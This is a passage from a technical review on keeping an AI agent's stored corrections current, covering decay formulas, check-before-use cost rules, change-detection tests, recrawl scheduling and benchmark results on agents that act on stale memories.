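A Weibull curve lets the risk of change rise or fall with age. It gives a weight of exp(−(t/η)^κ), where the scale η (eta) sets how long decay takes and the shape κ (kappa) sets how the risk changes with age. The weights below use a scale of 100 days.

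| Shape | Risk of change | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls with age | 73% | 37% | 18% |
| 1 | Constant, as in exponential decay | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | Rises with age | 99% | 37% | 0.01% |

A shape below 1 resembles the mixed store. A shape above 1 suits a policy that a team revises about once a year, since another change is unlikely in the week after a revision but likely eleven months later. One shape value cannot describe a risk that first falls and then rises, as when a new policy gets early fixes and then an annual review. It also cannot represent a known date, such as 1 September, which belongs in the record's period of validity.

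Lam, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this curve in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, as part of a conceptual framework that they have not tested. In their scheme, the system removes or archives any memory whose weight falls below one global threshold. If all memories share the same scale and shape, they all expire at the same age. With a scale of 100 days and a threshold of 0.5, a memory lasts 48 days at a shape of 0.5, 69 days at a shape of 1 and 83 days at a shape of 2. The choice of shape would matter more if different kinds of rule had different settings, or if the agent used the weight itself to decide when to check.

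Huang, Tian and colleagues (2025) originally used the formula in *LiCoMemory* to rank search results, multiplying each memory's similarity to the question by its weight. They set the scale to the median age of the memories retrieved for that question and keep the shape between 0 and 1, so that old but highly relevant memories can still rank well. A memory of median age therefore always gets a weight of 37 per cent, whether the median is two days or two years. The weight places newer memories ahead of equally relevant older ones, but it is not the probability that a memory is still valid.

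### When a check pays for itself

Even an accurate confidence doesn't settle whether the agent should check a correction before using it. That also depends on the cost of a check, k, and the loss from acting on a correction that no longer holds, L. If the agent acts without checking, its expected loss is (1 − c) × L, where c is its confidence. If it checks first, it pays k and avoids that loss. Checking is therefore cheaper when (1 − c) × L is greater than k, or

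c < 1 − k/L

With initial confidence c₀ and half-life h, confidence reaches this threshold at age h × log₂(c₀ / (1 − k/L)). If c₀ is 0.98, h is 180 days and a mistake costs 20 times as much as a check, the threshold is 0.95 and the check is due after about eight days. If a mistake costs four times as much, the threshold is 0.75 and the agent can wait about 70 days. If it costs more than 50 times as much, the agent should check before every use, even on the first day.

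When a mistake would be serious, the date of the check depends heavily on the reviewer's accuracy. With L at 20k, lowering the initial confidence from 0.98 to 0.96 moves the check from eight days to under three.

The rule is based on a single use of a correction. If a hundred customers will soon ask the same question, one check protects all of them, so it is worth making sooner. The rule also depends on confidence being a true probability. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a more elaborate version of the rule in a simulated environment of contacts, messages and phone settings. When the agent relied on raw confidence scores, it took a harmful action in 65.8 per cent of cases. After the researchers fitted the probabilities to past outcomes, it took no harmful actions, but it acted in only a third of cases instead of nearly all.

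Two further assumptions are that a check is always right and that it supplies the correct answer without extra work. Wang and colleagues drop both and also let the agent decline to act. They show that a check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does. As the possible loss rises, the best choice can therefore change from acting to checking, and then to declining without a check.

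For example, suppose the agent's confidence is 0.95, a check costs £1 and is right nine times in ten, and passing the customer to a person costs £10. A confirming check raises confidence to about 0.994, while a contradicting one lowers it to about 0.68. The agent should act unchecked if a mistake would cost less than about £53, and check first if it would cost between £53 and £1,520. Above that, it should pass the customer on without checking, because the risk left after a confirming check is too high to justify paying for one. Under the simpler rule, the agent would check from £20 upwards, because that rule leaves out false alarms and the £10 cost of acting on them.

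A decay formula doesn't account for how much harm a mistake would cause. Wang and colleagues kept the memory and the action the same and changed only the size of the loss. An agent that considered only freshness never checked, and 66.4 per cent of its high-loss cases ended in harm. An agent that also weighed the loss caused no harm in those cases. At medium loss, however, this second agent checked only 15.8 per cent of the time, and 64.2 per cent of cases ended in harm. The result depends on how accurately someone has estimated the loss from each possible mistake. The study used remembered facts in a simulation, not corrections from reviewers.

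### Corrections that forbid an action

The costs differ when a correction forbids something. Suppose the reviewer also told the retailer's agent never to refund a purchase to a different card, because thieves use such refunds to take money from stolen accounts. If the ban lapses while it is still needed, each refund it would have stopped costs £500. If it stays in force after the retailer has found a better safeguard, each affected customer must use a slower route, which costs £5.

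Keeping the ban is cheaper as long as c × £500 is greater than (1 − c) × £5, which is true until confidence falls to about 0.01. With an initial confidence of 0.98 and a half-life of 180 days, confidence takes more than three years to fall that far. At a confidence of 0.5, the expected cost per case is £250 for dropping the ban and £2.50 for keeping it.

A check can still be worthwhile much earlier. A reliable check that costs £1 pays for itself once (1 − c) × £5 exceeds £1, which happens after about 53 days. While the check is overdue, the agent should stop quoting the 30-day limit from memory and open the policy, but it should keep obeying the ban. If the store hid every record below a single confidence level, the agent would be less careful about refunds, and it would be more careful about returns limits only if it then looked them up.

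Effective bans also tend to look unused. If an agent obeys a ban on a certain type of refund, no new incident confirms that the ban is needed. A system that lowers its confidence in a rule whenever evidence for it stops arriving would therefore gradually remove the bans that work.

### Discounted counts of success and failure

If the system learns how each use of a correction turned out, it can estimate confidence from those results as well as from age. Brady's Springdrift scores each past case as (successes + 1) / (retrievals + 2), so a new case starts at one half and moves towards its observed success rate. But old results keep their full weight. If a case with 200 successes and no failures stopped working, it would take 201 failures to bring its score below one half.

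Discounted counts react faster. Before adding each new result, the system multiplies the totals of successes and failures by a factor γ (gamma) just below 1. Recent results then count most, and the total weight cannot exceed 1 / (1 − γ), which serves as the effective sample size. With γ at 0.95, the limit is 20 results, and confidence in the same rule would fall below one half after 14 failures.

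The disadvantage is that the score stays capped even for a rule that never stops working. With a total weight of 20, an endless run of successes gives a score of only 21/22, or about 0.955. If an agent used this score in the check-before-use rule, it would check every time a mistake would be more than 22 times as bad as having to check, however often the stored rule had worked. With γ at 0.99, the score could reach about 0.99, but it would then take about 69 failures to bring it below one half.

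The designer must also choose whether to discount with each use or each day. Discounting by use leaves an idle rule's score unchanged. Discounting by day moves the score back towards one half, which means it is unknown whether the rule is right, whereas exponential decay moves it towards zero, which means the rule is almost certainly wrong. If nobody has used a Christmas rule since January, it is more reasonable to treat the rule as uncertain than as almost certainly wrong.

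Either method needs results that reveal mistakes. A customer who is wrongly told "30 days" in September may thank the agent and leave, and the system would record a success. Xu and colleagues found the same problem in their tool experiments, where services accepted outdated calls without returning an error.

### Guarantees from bandit theory

Mathematicians have worked out how much a learner gains or loses by forgetting in bandit problems. In each round, the learner chooses one of several options and sees only the reward from that choice. A common method, the upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a margin for uncertainty to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The margin is larger for options with few results, so the learner occasionally retries them.

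*On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) studies two versions of the upper-confidence bound policy. One discounts old rewards, so evidence decays with age. The other uses only the rewards from a recent window of rounds, so older evidence expires. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) describes the window as a 100 per cent discount on everything older than a set age.

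The analysis assumes bounded, independent rewards whose averages stay fixed between abrupt changes at unknown times. Over T rounds with m changes, the number of times the learner picks an inferior option grows at most in proportion to √(Tm) × log T with discounting, and √(Tm log T) with a window. The constants depend on how close the options' average rewards are. To set the forgetting speed that achieves these rates, the designer must know T and roughly how many changes to expect. Garivier and Moulines also prove that no method can guarantee a total loss that grows more slowly than √T when the rewards may change. Both forgetting methods come within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

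If nothing ever changes, the best window is the whole history, and losses grow only with log T, where T is the number of rounds. A method that prepares for changes has losses that grow with √T, even if no change comes. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, log T grows by half, while √T grows tenfold. However, no method can do best both with and without changes. One that achieves the lower loss in a stable world can lose on the order of T / log T if a change occurs, because it so rarely retries options that once did badly.

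If changes keep arriving at a steady rate, the learner keeps losing some reward in every round. With rewards between 0 and 1 and one change per 1,000 rounds on average, the suggested settings give an effective sample size of about 126 rounds for discounting and a window of about 166 rounds. When changes are ten times rarer, these figures rise only to about 400 and 607. The learner should therefore forget its evidence well before the next change is likely, because a few hundred results are enough for a useful estimate.

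These guarantees apply most directly to corrections with uncertain benefits, such as "offer a voucher before passing an angry customer to a manager", because the agent can try both approaches and compare the results. For the 30-day limit, the agent would learn more from checking version 8 once than from 14 failures. The theory also assumes that the learner can safely retry an option, so it doesn't apply to the refund ban, where every experiment risks £500.

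Forgetting also has a different effect in a bandit problem than in most memory stores. As an option's old results fade, its uncertainty margin grows until the learner tries it again. A memory store that lowers a record's rank makes the agent less likely to see it, so the record may never get another test. To get the benefits that Garivier and Moulines prove, a designer would have to make the agent check a record when confidence in it is low.

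### Resetting the clock when the agent reads a memory

Every formula based on age needs a starting point. Brady uses the age of the fact, and *CAPTURE* uses the time since the fact was last corroborated. Lam and colleagues measure from the last successful retrieval in one definition and from the last valid use in another. If a retrieval counts as successful whenever the agent finds and reads the memory, every reading makes the memory look fresh.

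Restarting the clock whenever a record is used treats a sign of relevance as a sign of validity, as does deleting the least recently used record. With an initial confidence of 0.98, a half-life of 180 days and no restarts, the confidence of the record from 12 March falls to about 0.50 by 2 September. If the clock restarts each day when a customer asks, it is still about 0.98.

Resetting also disables the check-before-use rule for records that the agent reads often. If a check is due after eight days, as in the earlier example, a record that the agent reads at least once a week never becomes due for one.

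Using a correction without seeing an error can be evidence that the correction is still valid, if an error would have been visible. If the agent's confidence in a field name is 0.50 and a stale name would cause an error nine times in ten, one use without an error raises confidence to about 0.91. If only one customer in twenty would notice an outdated limit, one conversation without a complaint raises confidence from 0.50 to only 0.51. Many such conversations could add up to strong evidence, but only if the customers' responses are independent. They may all stay silent because none of them has seen version 8. If a mistake would never be visible, no number of uses should change the agent's confidence.

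*Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory system that runs in a web browser, partly avoids the problem by storing importance and confidence separately. Importance decays with a half-life, while confidence rises when something confirms a fact and falls when something contradicts it. But the system also counts a fact as confirmed when the agent has merely "seen" it again. If a customer repeats the 30 days that the agent quoted to her last week, the system could count the agent's own answer as new support. Corroboration in *CAPTURE* would have the same weakness if the system didn't trace where a statement came from.

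A store can avoid this by recording both when a correction was last read and when it was last verified. The reading date is useful for ranking and saving space, but only the verification date belongs in a confidence formula. Even verification should not always return a correction to its original schedule. In the mixed store, a new correction has a 53 per cent chance of lasting 90 days. If a reviewer finds it still valid at day 90, it has an 84 per cent chance of lasting another 90, because it is probably a durable one.

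## Theory of noticing change and scheduling checks

A decay curve lowers confidence in the 30-day limit at the same rate whether version 7 is still current or version 8 replaced it yesterday. Other methods rely on evidence of the change itself. Designers of reasoning programs recorded what each belief depends on, statisticians in quality control watched for a rise in failures, and designers of search engines worked out how to divide a limited number of checks among pages that keep changing. Most of this work predates AI agents and none of it concerns human corrections, so its results apply only where a store of corrections meets the same assumptions.

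### Tracking what a correction rests on

*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) describes a program that records the reasons for another program's beliefs. Each belief has one or more justifications, which list the other beliefs it depends on and can also list beliefs that must be absent. The system labels a belief "in" if at least one of its justifications currently holds and "out" if none does. A belief labeled "out" may still be true, but the system has no reason to hold it.

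The returns example needs five beliefs.

| Belief | What it rests on | In August | From 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 is in force | A notice from the policy team | Out | In |
| Version 7 is in force | No later version being in force | In | Out |
| Version 7 gives 30 days for marketplace orders | The reviewer's reading in March | In | In |
| The limit for marketplace orders is 30 days | The two beliefs about version 7 | In | Out |
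| The standard reply should quote 30 days | The 30-day limit | In | Out |

On 1 September someone enters the notice that version 8 is in force. The belief "Version 7 is in force" depended on there being no later version, so the system labels it "out". It then follows the recorded links to the 30-day limit and then to the standard reply. It doesn't need to check beliefs with no link to the policy, so each update stays small. The reviewer's reading stays "in" because version 7 did give 30 days.

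If version 8 changed only the wording on gift cards, whoever reads it can add the belief that version 8 also gives 30 days. That belief justifies the limit again, so the limit and the standard reply come back in without anyone rewriting them. If version 8 gives 21 days, the old limit stays out and the reader enters a new one.

Doyle also required support to be well founded, which means a belief can't support itself, even through a chain of other beliefs. A customer who repeats the agent's own 30-day answer therefore adds no independent support. If the store recorded where her remark came from, both the remark and the limit lose their support when version 8 arrives.

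The links can also be followed in the other direction when something contradicts a belief. Suppose a customer produces a receipt showing 21 days. Doyle's method, called dependency-directed backtracking, traces the contradicted belief to the assumptions under it, which here are that version 7 is in force and that the reviewer read it correctly. If the agent also recorded why it applied the rule to this customer, the trace includes a third assumption, that hers is a marketplace order. Someone still has to check whether each assumption holds.

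### Dependencies that nobody recorded

If a reviewer enters "quote 30 days" without a source, the system stores a belief that doesn't depend on any other record. A change of policy therefore won't remove it, and it stays until somebody deletes it by hand. Incomplete records cause the same problem. If the reviewer cites version 7 but not the order system's field for the deadline, and the vendor later renames that field, the system has no link from the field to the belief.

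The system also depends on someone recording changes. If nobody records that version 8 is in force, every label stays as it was. Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name" for this kind of program, which keeps beliefs consistent with the recorded reasons but cannot compare those reasons with the world.

Links that are too broad cause false alarms. In Salas's synthetic test, withdrawing every record linked to an amended document would have been wrong two times in three. Linking the correction only to the section on marketplace orders would avoid many of these false alarms, but it would miss a new definition of "marketplace order" in another section.

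The links are harder to record in agents that run on language models. A rule-based program can log which beliefs it used in each step of its reasoning. When a language model writes a summary after reading 20 records, the software can log which records the model read but not which ones affected the wording. Linking the summary to all 20 would suspend it too often, but the model could leave some out if asked to name its sources.

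### The cumulative-sum test

If nobody recorded what a correction depends on, its results may still show that something has changed. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test for this purpose in 1954, and *Change Detection Algorithms*, a textbook chapter, derives it in several ways. The designer states two failure rates, one for a sound correction and one for a correction that has stopped working. The score for each new result is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the second rate to its probability under the first.

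Suppose a sound correction fails 5 per cent of the time and a stale one 50 per cent. The test keeps a running sum that starts at zero. A failure is ten times as likely if the correction is stale, so it adds ln(0.50/0.05), or 2.30, to the sum. A success is about half as likely if the correction is stale, so it adds ln(0.50/0.95), or −0.64. The test resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold, here 4.6.

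| Use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Success | Failure | Success | Success | Success | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Sum | 0 | 2.30 | 1.66 | 1.02 | 0.38 | 0 | 2.30 | 4.61, alarm |

Two failures in a row raise the alarm, but four successes in a row cancel one failure. The scores average about −0.50 while the correction is sound, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. Once the correction is stale, they average about +0.83 and the sum climbs.

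The floor at zero keeps a long good record from hiding a new problem. Without it, 200 successes would lower the sum to about −128, and it would then take 58 failures in a row to reach the threshold. Page saw the procedure as a repeated test that restarts whenever the evidence favours "no change". He argued on intuitive grounds that zero was the best point to restart, and mathematicians later proved this.

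With these settings, a stale correction triggers an alarm after about five uses on average, and a sound one triggers a false alarm about once in 370 uses. That false alarm rate is acceptable for one correction but tiring for people reviewing a large store. If agents use each of 1,000 sound corrections once a day, reviewers would get two or three false alarms daily. A threshold of 6.9 would require three failures in a row instead of two and make false alarms much rarer, but detecting a real change would take about three more uses.

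Smaller changes are harder to detect. *Sentinel lymph node biopsy for breast cancer using methylene blue dye*, a study of surgeons learning a procedure, set the acceptable failure rate at 15 per cent and the unacceptable rate at 30 per cent. These rates give scores, before rescaling, of 0.69 for a failure and −0.19 for a success. At a threshold of 4.6, raising the alarm would take seven failures in a row.

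Unreported failures have a similar effect. Suppose the 30-day answer is wrong for every customer in September, but only one in twenty complains. With the usual 5 per cent who complain about other things, the observed failure rate is about 10 per cent. The test above would mostly miss this, because its sum climbs steadily only when more than about 22 per cent of results are failures. A test designed to detect a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would catch it, but only after roughly 200 wrong answers.

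### ADWIN's adaptive window

The simplest cumulative-sum test requires the designer to know the failure rate before a change and to guess the rate after it. *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) presents ADWIN, a method that needs neither rate. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and, as new ones arrive, splits the window at many points to compare the average of the older part with that of the newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the oldest results. The window therefore grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. The fixed windows that Garivier and Moulines studied require the designer to guess how often changes will come.

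In the basic version, a split counts as a change if the gap between the averages is at least

√( ln(4n/δ) × (1/n₀ + 1/n₁) / 2 )

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of older and newer results, n is their total, and δ (delta) is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm at each step. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on both false alarms and missed changes.

Those guarantees require a lot of data. If the failure rate is 5 per cent for 100 results and then rises to 50 per cent, the formula with δ at 0.2 per cent needs about 45 of the newer results to confirm the change, compared with about five for the cumulative-sum test. The cumulative-sum test is faster because its designer specified the exact change to detect. ADWIN suits a correction with many results and an unknown normal failure rate, such as a rule for sorting incoming email.

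### Corrections that yield no feedback

Both methods count uses rather than days. An agent that quotes the returns limit ten times a day could produce five results in a morning. For a rule that it uses once a month, a change would take five months to detect with the cumulative-sum test and nearly four years with ADWIN, even if every failure were visible. The Christmas gift rule might become stale in February and produce no evidence until the following January.

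Combining the results of several corrections helps to reveal a change only when they fail together. If 50 corrections cite the same policy and agents use each one once a month, the system gets 50 results a month. A new policy that invalidates most of the corrections would quickly stand out. If it invalidates only one, and that correction then fails half the time, the combined failure rate rises only from 5 per cent to 5.9 per cent.

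A correction that stops an action also removes the results that would show whether the correction is still needed. A cumulative sum for the refund ban would stay at zero whether or not the danger had passed. The remaining feedback is one-sided, because honest customers complain about the slower route while prevented thefts leave no trace.

*Crawling the Web* (Cho, 2001) distinguishes passive from active monitoring. A passive system, such as a web cache, sees an item only when its users ask for it, while an active one, such as a search engine's crawler revisiting pages, chooses when to look. For the refund ban, active monitoring could mean asking the fraud team at set times whether the danger remains, or having investigators examine a sample of refused requests. Neither requires the agent to risk £500 on an experiment.

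### How fresh regular checks keep a store

Checking on a schedule doesn't depend on recorded links or visible failures. Suppose someone compares a correction with its source every T days and fixes it if the source has changed. Right after a check it is valid. If changes arrive at a constant rate r, the chance that it is still valid t days later is exp(−rt), as in exponential decay. The average of this over the whole interval, called freshness, is

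(1 − exp(−rT)) / (rT)

This is the share of the time for which the correction is up to date.

| Time between checks | Rule changes monthly | Rule changes yearly | Rule changes every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 89% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 30 days | 64% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 90 days | 32% | 89% | 99% |
| 365 days | 8% | 63% | 95% |

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness*, used this formula to study how often search engines should revisit web pages. Checking a page as often as it changes, on average, keeps the search engine's copy up to date only 63 per cent of the time, because some changes come soon after a check and others come in pairs. Reaching 80 per cent requires slightly more than twice as many checks as changes. At one check per change, choosing pages at random instead of checking each at regular intervals lowers the figure from 63 to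 50 per cent. A retailer should therefore review its corrections in a fixed rotation rather than pull a random sample each week.

To test the assumption that pages change at a constant rate, Cho and Garcia-Molina visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for more than four months in 1999. The gaps between changes fitted the theory well. But daily visits could not show the timing of several changes within one day, and four months was too short for pages that rarely change. They also note that pages with regular updates may not fit the theory. Many company policies are updated regularly. If a returns policy changes only on 1 January, a single check each year on 2 January keeps the correction up to date for nearly the whole year, whereas the formula gives 63 per cent of the year for yearly checks.

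The schedule also needs an estimate of the rate of change, and checks tend to undercount changes. In Cho's example, a crawler visits a page daily for ten days and finds it changed on six visits. Dividing six by ten gives 0.6 changes a day, but this misses any additional changes between visits. Correcting for them gives about 0.8. A company with dated versions of its policies avoids the problem because it can count every change.

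### Dividing a limited number of checks

Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that checking each correction in proportion to how often it changes never does better than checking all of them equally often, and does worse whenever the rates of change differ. Their example has five items that change between one and five times a day, and enough capacity for five checks a day in total. This table uses years instead of days, which doesn't change the result.

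| Changes a year | Equal checks | Proportional checks | Best for freshness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | 0 |
| Average freshness | 36.5% | 31.7% | 37.4% |

The best schedule includes no checks of the item that changes most, because that item soon changes again and a check does little good. Cho and Garcia-Molina compare an item that changes nine times a day with one that changes once a day. They roughly estimate that a single check keeps the slower item up to date for an extra quarter of a day on average, and the faster one for only a thirty-sixth of a day.

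Most of the gain in the table comes from switching from proportional to equal checks, and the best schedule adds little more. The differences grow when change rates vary more widely. Cho used change rates measured on real web pages to predict the freshness of a collection whose crawler averages one visit per page per month. Predicted freshness was 12 per cent with proportional checks, 57 per cent with equal checks and 62 per cent with the best schedule. A company that doesn't know how often its rules change can therefore start with equal checks and lose fairly little freshness.

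The advice to ignore the fastest item depends on the schedule's goal. Under the freshness measure, a correction that has been wrong for a day counts the same as one that has been wrong for a year. Cho and Garcia-Molina also minimised the average time since an outdated item first went wrong. With that goal, the best number of checks in the same example ranges from 0.84 for the slowest item to 1.09 for the fastest, so all items are checked about equally often. This suits corrections that do more damage the longer they stay wrong, such as one that puts an error in every later invoice.

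Leaving an item unchecked is also riskier in a memory store than in a search engine, because an agent would act on an old correction, while a search engine can show an old copy of a page with little harm. If a correction changes too often to be worth a scheduled check, it should be removed from the store or replaced with an instruction to look up the current value.

### When some corrections matter more

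Reviewers' time should also go to the corrections that affect the most customers or could do the most harm. Doubling an item's importance can much more than double the number of checks it gets. In Cho's example with two levels of importance, an item that changes three times a day gets no checks at importance 1 and 1.62 checks a day at importance 2.

Azar, Horvitz and colleagues (2018), in *Tractable near-optimal policies for crawling*, found an exact solution for any mix of importance and change rates, assuming that checks happen at random times. The method divides each item's importance by its rate of change and gives no checks to items below a cut-off. Every other item gets

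√(importance × change rate / cut-off) − change rate

checks per unit of time, with the cut-off chosen so that the total fits the budget. Azar and colleagues then converted the result into a regular rotation, which reached 99 per cent of the best possible score in their experiments.

Suppose the retailer can make at most 12 checks a year for three corrections. Importance is the number of uses a year multiplied by the harm of a mistake.

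| Correction | Uses a year | Changes a year | Checks if all mistakes are equally harmful | Checks if a promotion mistake is ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace returns limit | 5,000 | 1 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| Terms of the weekly promotion | 1,000 | 52 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Warranty period | 200 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

When all mistakes are equally harmful, the promotion gets no checks, even though agents use it five times as often as the warranty period. When a promotion mistake is ten times as harmful as the others, the promotion gets 6.9 of the 12 checks. But its terms change 52 times, so the stored version would still be right only about 12 per cent of the time, and the stored returns limit would be right 83 per cent of the time instead of 92. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the agent must answer from stored corrections. A retailer that worried about promotion mistakes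 would have the agent read the current terms before each answer and use all 12 checks on the other two corrections.

Azar and colleagues also show that the same schedule is best if an item's value fades exponentially after each check instead of dropping to zero when the item changes. A system that attaches decaying confidence to its corrections can therefore use this schedule for its checks, provided each correction's decay rate matches how often the rule changes.

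### Combining the methods

The three approaches fail in different places.

| Method | What it needs | False alarms | Blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency tracking | A recorded source and version, and news of each change | Changes to the source that leave the rule intact | Unrecorded dependencies, and mistakes in the original reading |
| Monitoring outcomes | Frequent use and visible failures; for the cumulative-sum test, also a known normal failure rate | Chance runs of failures, and failures with another cause | Rare rules, silent failures and bans |
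| Scheduled checks | Reviewers' time, a reliable source and a rough rate of change | Few, apart from a checker's own mistakes, though many checks find nothing | Changes between checks, and items that get no checks |

Dependency tracking can react on the day version 8 takes effect, before any customer hears the wrong limit. It would not detect that the reviewer had misread version 7. Monitoring outcomes could catch that mistake if customers complained, and a second person could catch it in a scheduled check. If a correction has no recorded source, the person doing a scheduled check may first have to find out where the rule came from.

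A notice that a document has changed can also help determine what to check next. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) extends the crawling theory to signals of change that are sometimes wrong. Reviewers could likewise treat a new policy version as a reason to check the linked corrections soon rather than to withdraw them all.

The response to a signal should depend on what the correction does. Suppose the reviewer recorded that the refund ban exists because the payment system can't confirm who owns a card. When the retailer installs a system that can, dependency tracking would label the ban "out", even though the ban had never produced a result that anyone could monitor. The ban should still stay in force until the fraud team confirms that the new safeguard works.

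## Experiments on whether agents notice stale memories

Recorded dependencies and failure counts can signal that a correction needs attention. An agent that runs on a language model might also notice this on its own by comparing an old record with newer evidence. Several groups tested this in 2026 and found that agents often missed the change or answered with the old value anyway. All of these tests concern agent memory in general. The stored records were users' remarks, invented facts or entries from public data, none of which a reviewer had approved as a correction.

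Suppose that on 3 September the retailer's memory store holds the 30-day correction and a note that a marketplace seller asked in a chat where to order the new "21-day returns" labels. A customer asks how long she has to return an order. The search may find the correction but not the note, so the agent never receives the newer evidence. The search may find both, but the agent may not work out that the labels contradict the correction. Or the agent may be able to say, if asked, that the limit has changed, yet still quote 30 days to the customer. The customer gets the same wrong answer in all three cases, but better search would help only in the first.

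### Changes that nobody announces

*STALE* tests whether agents notice changes that a user implies but doesn't state. It has 400 scenarios on more than 100 everyday topics, such as commuting, diet and working hours. In each scenario, one remark by the user supports a belief about her, and a later remark makes that belief wrong without a phrase such as "I no longer". Language models wrote the remarks, and researchers reviewed every pair. Software then placed each pair in a history of 50 conversations, about 150,000 tokens (word fragments) in total. The other conversations were unrelated to the change.

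In half the scenarios, both remarks concern the same attribute. For example, a user says that she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the other half, the later remark reports a change in a different attribute that makes the old belief false. For example, a user who cycles to work later mentions breaking a leg, and the agent has to know that a broken leg rules out cycling.

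A retailer's corrections can go stale in both ways. The 21-day labels directly concern the stored returns limit. But if a reviewer had told the agent to send returned goods to a depot in Leeds, a notice that the depot's lease has ended would make that correction stale without mentioning returns.

Some of the indirect scenarios require a lot of guesswork. In one, a user who has got used to the pace of life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot after a spell of dry heat. The agent is supposed to infer that the user no longer lives in Portland, though the user could just be travelling. The marking makes some allowance for this, because an answer to a direct question passes if it recognises that the old belief may no longer hold.

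### One scenario and its three questions

Each scenario comes with three questions, for 1,200 in total. The researchers illustrate them with a user who loves a daily ten-mile bike ride to the office and later complains about having to keep a leg cast on for at least six more weeks.

| Type of question | What the agent has to answer | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Does the user still cycle to the office? | Probably not, because of the cast | Yes, or a claim not to know |
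| Outdated premise | The user enjoys cycling to work, so recommend a new scenic route for tomorrow | An answer that points out the injury | A cycling route |
| Ordinary task | The user has a meeting at the office tomorrow and needs the best way to get there | A taxi, or another plan that suits the cast | The bike, or vague general advice |

The model answers each question in a separate call, so one answer can't help with another. Only the direct question draws attention to the possible change. At the retailer, an auditor might ask whether the 30-day limit still applies, but a customer is more likely to say "I have 30 days, so can you book a collection for day 28?" or ask when she must send something back.

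The cast rules out cycling only for a while, so the researchers dated the questions to fall while the new circumstances still applied.

### Results by model and memory system

The table shows the share of correct answers for some of the systems. Each memory system ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Without a memory system, GPT-4o-mini read a shortened history that still contained both remarks.

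| System | Same attribute: direct | Same: premise | Same: task | Other attribute: direct | Other: premise | Other: task | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 30% | 71% | 69% | 14% | 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% | 4% | 39% | 42% | 3.5% | 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% | 2% | 29% | 9% | 2% | 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30% | 0% | 11% | 9.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
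| LightMem | 52.5% | 1% | 23.5% | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| mem0 | 17% | 1% | 22% | 3.5% | 0% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10% | 0% | 19% | 3% | 1% | 3% | 6.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of any existing model or memory system, at 55.2 per cent. When both remarks concerned the same attribute, it recognised the change in 92 per cent of scenarios when asked directly, but rejected the outdated premise in only 30 per cent. So in at least 62 per cent of these scenarios, it recognised the change when asked but still went along with a request that assumed the old belief. The direct question may prompt a comparison that the model doesn't otherwise make, so this doesn't prove that it knowingly used the old belief.

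The lower scores on ordinary tasks may partly reflect marking errors. A language model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 95.8 per cent of a sample of 240. On ordinary tasks, however, it rejected about one in six of the answers that people accepted. If that rate applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro, its corrected score would be about 85 per cent instead of 71. Marking errors don't explain the scores on outdated premises in the same way, because there the marker rejected only about one in 14 of the answers that people accepted.

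Adding a memory system rarely helped. LightMem doubled GPT-4o-mini's overall score, but the other four systems tested scored slightly lower than the model alone reading its shortened history. The strongest models in the test date from February and March 2026, and newer ones may do better. Each history also contains only one relevant change, whereas a retailer's policy might change several times a year.

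### Newer evidence that never reaches the agent

*STALE* also examined what LightMem's search returned. For direct questions, the 20 records it retrieved included the newer evidence in 77.5 per cent of cases, and the agent still answered 56.1 per cent of those wrongly. Together with LightMem's overall results, these figures imply that the agent had the newer evidence for about seven in ten of its wrong answers, so missing evidence can explain only about three in ten.

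When a store keeps every version of a fact, search has trouble telling old versions from current ones. *StaleBench* tested this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team or a city's head of government. The question "which team does he play for now?" matches the old statement about as well as the current one. A search that ranks statements by similarity put an outdated version first for 53 per cent of questions. Putting the newer of the two most similar statements first raised the share of questions with a current version on top from 46.4 to 92.5 per cent. But the agent still received the old version in second place, and one of the two models tested then answered worse than with the original ranking.

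Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, describe how to find where an answer went wrong by asking the same questions under three conditions. In the first, the agent uses its memory as normal. In the second, a perfect search of what the agent stored replaces the agent's own search. In the third, the agent receives the relevant passages of the original conversations. In the last two conditions, it gets the right value together with competing ones and has to choose. If an agent scored 40, 70 and 90 per cent, for example, search would account for 30 points of error, poor storage for 20 and poor use of the evidence for 10.

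They tested ten memory systems on simulated histories of 50 sessions, in which some facts changed. The table shows how often five of the systems, and one that searches the raw conversations, answered with an outdated version of a fact. The last column shows how many facts had disappeared from memory by the end.

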